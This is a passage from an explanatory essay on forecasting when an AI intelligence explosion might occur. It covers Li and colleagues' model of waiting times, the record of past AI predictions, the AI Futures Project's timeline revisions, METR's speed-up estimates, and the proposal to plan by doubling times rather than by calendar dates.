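If each improvement adds 1%, the first wait averages two days and hundreds more follow, so the long and short waits largely cancel out. If each improvement doubles *A*, the first wait averages 4.5 months, almost a quarter of the total, and later waits can't make up for a long first one.

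How well anyone could date an explosion therefore depends partly on who is right in an old disagreement about AI. Hanson thinks progress depends on thousands of small insights, which would make the date fairly predictable if the other numbers were known. Yudkowsky thinks one modest change in design could make an enormous difference, in which case even a perfect model would give only a wide range of dates.

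Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, and the model leaves out shortages of computing and data. It also defines the explosion as the moment when *A* becomes infinite, which can't happen in the version where there is a delay before each improvement helps researchers. For these reasons, the months in the table matter less than how the uncertainty behaves.

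### Closer but no clearer

The uncertainty in the forecast date shrinks as the explosion approaches, but only in proportion to the time left.

After any number of improvements, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each improvement doubles *A*, there is always a 90% probability that the time left before the explosion is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time. That range is 2.1 to 7.1 months when doublings take a month on average, and 15 to 50 days when they take a week. The latest likely date is always more than three times as far away as the earliest.

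By contrast, the margin of error for von Foerster and colleagues' population singularity fell from about 25% of the time remaining, for a forecast made in Charlemagne's day, to about 8% for one made in 1960. The relative error shrank because later forecasters had more data to estimate the curve. Li and colleagues assume the forecaster already knows the curve exactly, so the uncertainty they calculate is a minimum that more data can't reduce.

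### An infinite average wait

Real forecasters don't know the curve, so they are uncertain about *r*. If a forecaster is certain that *r* is above 1, and therefore that an explosion will come, but thinks *r* may be only slightly above 1, the average waiting time is infinite.

To see why, let ε stand for λ − β, which is above zero exactly when *r* is above 1. If we ignore the randomness, the time to the explosion is inversely proportional to ε. At the starting growth rate in the table, it is 17 months if ε is 0.39, 14 years if ε is 0.039 and 139 years if ε is 0.0039. If all small values of ε are about equally likely, ε is a tenth as likely to fall between 0.0039 and 0.039 as between 0.039 and 0.39, but the waits are ten times as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each of the infinitely many tenfold ranges below them adds that amount too, so the average is infinite.

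The median doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one of the published 90% ranges for *r*, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that an explosion ever happens. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Including the cases in which *r* is too low for an explosion, the chance of no explosion within ten years is about 31%.

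A useful forecast has to give the probabilities for several dates, because the median alone would make the explosion sound imminent and the average alone would make it sound infinitely remote.

### Late confirmation

If researchers could confirm early that progress was accelerating, uncertainty about the date would matter less. Li and colleagues test how early they could confirm it by imagining an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives. The observer must decide whether progress is steady or has been accelerating from the start, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

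| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If each improvement doubles software's quality, the observer can't be confident that progress is accelerating until software is 512 times as good as at the start and improving about eleven times as fast. A few short waits between improvements don't prove acceleration, because they are also common when progress is steady.

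The test makes the observer's task easier by assuming they know the original rate of progress and exactly how much each improvement would speed it up. Real observers see benchmark scores and model releases, often months late. But they also have evidence that the test leaves out, such as what AI agents do inside a company, and they can act on a suspicion before they reach 95% confidence.

### The record of dated forecasts

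The history of AI forecasting gives little reason to expect precision. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The predictions contradicted one another considerably, and most commonly put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

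Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) best-known finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their review therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless.

A collection of published predictions may also give too much weight to people who expect AI soon, since they have more reason to publish a date. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed other researchers, and most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, but the review seems to have counted the survey as one prediction.

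In a later study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and his co-authors examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

The deadlines for some old predictions have not yet passed. Vinge's predicted range ends in 2030, and AI Impacts notes Kurzweil's bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

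More recently, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd judges that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

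Early forecasts that failed are therefore poor evidence that today's short forecasts are wrong. But even if Todd's favourable verdict on the company leaders is right, the true wait could be three times as long as forecast.

A forecast is also hard to learn from if nobody can check it before its date arrives. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, using its own definition of "powerful AI", and wished that Anthropic had also predicted what would happen along the way.

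### A forecast that kept moving

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes intermediate predictions and explains its revisions. In its best-known work, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because the many later years, though each unlikely, are together more likely than not.

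The group has since forecast two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
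|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. New data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which shortens the remaining wait by 27% if nothing else changes. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that shortens it by another six months.

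Neither the doubling time nor the required horizon is easy to know. The group came to doubt that any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates company revenue. The other, their favourite, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. In its simplest form, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

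months left = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other values from the update.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
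| Required speed-up of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 4, from the same surveys | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |

The present speed-up affects the date more than the required one does, although it is the only quantity here that researchers could measure today. The dates implied by METR's result and Anthropic's surveys are 20 months apart. METR thinks its measurements were too low, and the forecasters think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up, so the true figure may lie between the two.

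In August the revenue, time-horizon and coding methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. In August the group had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but by November it estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of that scenario.

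All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at nearly all mental work before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

The group updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for November, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Requiring the futures to also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because it ruled out many with faster growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Measured from November 2026, the latest of these dates is about six times as far away as the earliest.

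The methods also share a weakness, because METR's estimate influenced the new forecasts more than anything else did. When a result is so unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that AI's contribution was smaller. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree.

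OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep the latest AI rather than return to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. With a speed-up of 7 in November 2026, the August formula gives a date of July 2027, and with 1.3 it gives May 2029. The formula is for coding and these figures are for research as a whole, but the gap shows how much the date depends on how a company questions its staff.

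Tadepalli also argues that we can't date superintelligence from METR's report, even if the report is right about AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields before it surpasses experts in them, and METR didn't study that step.

More data won't necessarily narrow the forecast. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty, a member of the AI Futures Project answered that the uncertainty should fall on average but "could easily go up". For example, if AI turned out to be further away than expected, the probability would spread over more years.

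### A date or a doubling time?

Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. In their example where each improvement is a doubling, the forecast would put the explosion 2.1 to 7.1 doubling times away. If progress slowed, the estimated wait would lengthen as soon as researchers measured the slowdown, whereas a published date stays the same until somebody revises it.

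The numbers 2.1 and 7.1 are uncertain because they depend on λ and β. If we ignore randomness, the explosion is 3.7 doubling times away when λ − β is 0.39, but 14 when it is 0.1. Besides measuring one doubling time, forecasters therefore need to establish how quickly successive doubling times are shrinking, which takes longer.

Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" already depends on an observed rate, so applying it requires a reliable measurement but no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Cotra explains that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In its filing before going public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

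According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 than 2. METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, and METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

A forecast based on doubling times would need companies to run the same tests for years, include unreleased models and report the results promptly. The time horizon is a natural measure to track, but its length depends heavily on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 20 corresponds to 17 months of progress. If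 this factor stayed constant, both kinds of task would have the same doubling time, so the doubling time is a better indicator than the horizon itself. If the factor keeps changing, forecasters need a separate doubling time for each kind of task.

Staff surveys would be more informative if they asked what researchers would give up to keep AI, as OpenAI's did, rather than how much faster they feel they work. Besides tracking progress per unit of research computing, companies could record how much each change improves their software. If most of the gains come from a few large changes, forecasts need a wide range even when average progress looks smooth.

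The longer a response takes, the earlier people must act on these indicators. In the example with doubling-sized improvements, a government that needs three months to act and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion must start while the average doubling time is at least 1.4 months. If it needs a year, it must start while the average is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with doublings every 4.5 months, so a year-long response would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time even if it started on the first day.
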